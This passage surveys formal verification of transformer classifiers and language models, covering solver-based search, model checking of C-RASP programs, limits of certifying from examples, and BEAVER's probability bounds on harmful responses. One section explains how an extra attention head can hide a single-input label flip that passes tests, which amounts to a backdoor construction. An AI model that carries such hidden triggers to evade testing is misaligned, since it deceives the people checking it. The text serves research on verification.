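Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed model rounds its calculations. The competition's organisers check every claimed counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a point very close to the threshold can still depend on numerical details.

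### Exhaustive search up to a stated length

A solver can search all messages up to a chosen length without running the classifier on each one. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and an SMT solver also handles numbers. For messages of three tokens, the formula has variables for the tokens and for every number the classifier computes, conditions that connect these variables, and a condition that the classifier outputs the label in question. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the token values form a witness. If it proves that no such values exist, there is no witness of length three.

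Repeating this for every length up to n would justify the claim that no message of at most n tokens gets the label. But the formulas are hard to solve because attention multiplies unknown queries by unknown keys, and softmax adds exponentials. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, exact methods can settle small cases but are impractical for larger models with ordinary softmax attention.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) demonstrates verification on a small transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model has two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket, each with 128 possible inputs. Its attention uses sparsemax, a piecewise-linear substitute for softmax that can give a position a weight of exactly zero. For each task, a solver proved that a circuit, a small set of the model's connections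 that is enough for the task, chooses correctly on all 128 inputs.

Somani notes that running the circuit 128 times would also have proved this. The solver was more useful for the claim that changing each coordinate of the final vector by up to 0.01 never changes the choice, because that claim covers infinitely many vectors.

Even here, success depended on details of the architecture. When Somani retrained the model with the same design, the check of the final vector returned "unknown" for both tasks, although no violation turned up. For 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, the region around the vector crossed a boundary between linear pieces of the normalisation step. A model without normalisation passed. Removing normalisation also reduced the formula for a five-connection circuit from about 113,000 to 66,000 conditions per connection.

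Output reachability is decidable for classifiers with unique-hard attention even when input length is unlimited, so in principle a solver would not need a length limit. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that checking whether two such classifiers are equivalent is also EXPSPACE-complete. They pose the challenge of making symbolic verification methods work for transformers in practice.

### Programs that a model checker can analyse

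Another option is to verify a C-RASP program instead of a network. C-RASP programs count earlier positions and compare the counts. Jiang and colleagues translate them into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. A Lustre variable has a value at every time step and can refer to its own previous value. The count #a becomes a variable whose new value is its old value, plus 1 if the current token is a. Because Lustre works on endless streams, the translation adds an end marker to the string and a filler symbol after it.

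The model checker Kind 2 tests a condition at every step, such as that program Q accepts every string program P accepts. If the condition fails, Kind 2 returns a string as a counterexample. To prove that the condition always holds, Kind 2 uses induction, which can cover strings of every length.

Suppose P accepts when #a > 2·#b, and Q accepts when #a ≥ #b. To prove that Q accepts every input P accepts, we need the additional fact that #b is never negative. This is true at the start and remains true after every token, and the inclusion follows directly from it. If counts could be negative, the inclusion would fail. With #a = −5 and #b = −3, P would accept because −5 > −6, but Q would reject because −5 < −3.

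No tool can prove every true inclusion, because the problem is undecidable. Jiang and colleagues therefore set a time limit of 300 seconds. They tested 18 languages on two tasks. One was to find a smaller program equivalent to a given one, and the other was to learn a program that fits labelled examples and accepts only strings that a given specification allows. In both tasks, a random search proposes a program and Kind 2 checks it. If the check fails, the counterexample guides the next round.

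The search for a smaller equivalent program succeeded for 15 of the 18 languages. These are some of the results:

| Language | Rounds | Search time | Kind 2 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More a's than b's | 9 | 4.8 s | 19.9 s |
| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |
| Brackets nested at most two deep | 27 | 63.9 s | 90.8 s |
| Brackets nested at most twelve deep | 22 | no result | no result |

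Learning under a specification succeeded for 11 languages.

These proofs apply to the programs, not to any trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues propose C-RASP programs as analysable surrogates for transformers, but their method learns the program from 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 letters rather than extracting it from a network. After a successful check, a user can claim that the program meets the specification on strings of every length. To make the same claim about a network, the user would also have to prove that the network and the program agree on every string, which is another equivalence problem.

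### A transformer rebuilt for proof

Somani also changed a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, to make proofs about it possible. The model uses sparsemax and, in its feedforward networks, a ReLU-like function, both of which are piecewise linear. Further training made it possible to remove all 25 normalisation steps with little loss of accuracy. Somani then replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with short programs that read only token identities and positions. For a given prompt, these programs select fixed positions, so there is no need to multiply the queries and keys.

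The finished circuit for closing quotation marks has three connections, which lead from the embedding through the first feedforward network and one programmed head to the output. In 66.61 seconds, the verifier proved that this circuit chooses correctly between single and double quotation marks on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and that small changes to the final vector don't affect the choice.

Without normalisation, this last check is simple arithmetic. Suppose the correct mark's score is 0.06 higher than the other's, and the absolute differences between their output weights add up to 3. Changing every coordinate of the final vector by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most 3ε, so the correct mark still has the higher score as long as ε is below 0.02.

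The proof covers the rebuilt circuit on the listed prompts. It doesn't show how the original model worked, and the solver found an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. The rebuilt model also has other ways to reach the same answer, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after Somani switched off the programmed heads. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that passed every test needed all 144 attention heads, and Somani did not verify it at this scale.

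### Testing on examples

Testing needs no access to the weights and works for models of any size, but it doesn't provide certainty. Random tests can establish, with high confidence, an upper bound on the error rate for inputs drawn from the same distribution. Proving that a classifier is correct on every input would require enough test examples to rule out every incorrect classifier it could be.

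Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that certifying from labelled examples which function a transformer computes can take exponentially many examples. They consider transformers with average-hard attention, limited precision and inputs of n bits. If an architecture is enlarged by one attention head in the last layer and six coordinates in each vector, then distinguishing any given function that the original architecture can compute from all others that the larger one can compute requires labelled examples of all 2ⁿ possible inputs.

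The proof constructs classifiers that are wrong on a single input. Suppose the correct classifier reads three-token messages made of *hello* and *prize*. A deceptive classifier stores one message, such as "prize prize hello", and uses the extra head to look for a position where the input differs from the stored message. If it finds none, the extra coordinates carry a signal to the output that reverses the label. The two classifiers agree on all other messages.

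There are eight possible messages, so there are eight deceptive classifiers, and each labelled example rules out only one. With 40 tokens, there are about 1.1 trillion deceptive classifiers. Before the enlargement, a number of examples polynomial in n may be enough for some functions, if the precision grows only logarithmically and the number of parameters only polynomially.

Accepting a fixed error rate makes the task much easier, because a polynomial number of well-chosen examples is then enough. But an error rate of 1% on 100-bit inputs still allows more than 10²⁸ wrong answers.

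Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such errors in trained models. They trained 150 encoders to check additions of 10-bit numbers. All 150 passed two tests without a mistake. Each test used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, and presented each pair with its correct sum and with every sum that differs from it in one bit. Ten of the encoders still made errors on a larger test set, and no two of them failed on the same input.

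Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten faulty encoders, but a tester doesn't know which ones to choose. A tester who samples at random needs 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of catching all ten. For 12-bit numbers, 44 of 150 encoders made errors after passing the same kind of checks.

The theorem applies only to testers who see only inputs and labels. A verifier that reads the weights could detect the extra head. A user who relies on tests alone may claim that the classifier was correct on the tested inputs. If those inputs were a random sample, the user may also claim that errors are probably rare among inputs of the same kind.

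### Probabilities for a given prompt

For text-generating models, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed program checks whether each finished response is acceptable.

Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.6, the unacceptable ones have 0.1, and the unfinished ones have 0.3. The probability of an acceptable response must be between 0.6 and 0.9. If the owner requires at least 0.95, the prompt is certainly too risky, but if the owner requires 0.8, the method must explore more of the tree before it can determine whether the prompt meets the requirement.

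Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic text. On the same budget, their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a method based on random responses did.

Each result concerns a single prompt, so the method does not have to search all possible inputs. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sample randomly from a specified collection. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their collection were risky for every model and task. A user can therefore claim a proven range for one prompt, or a statistical estimate for prompts from that collection. Neither claim covers a new prompt that an attacker writes outside the collection.
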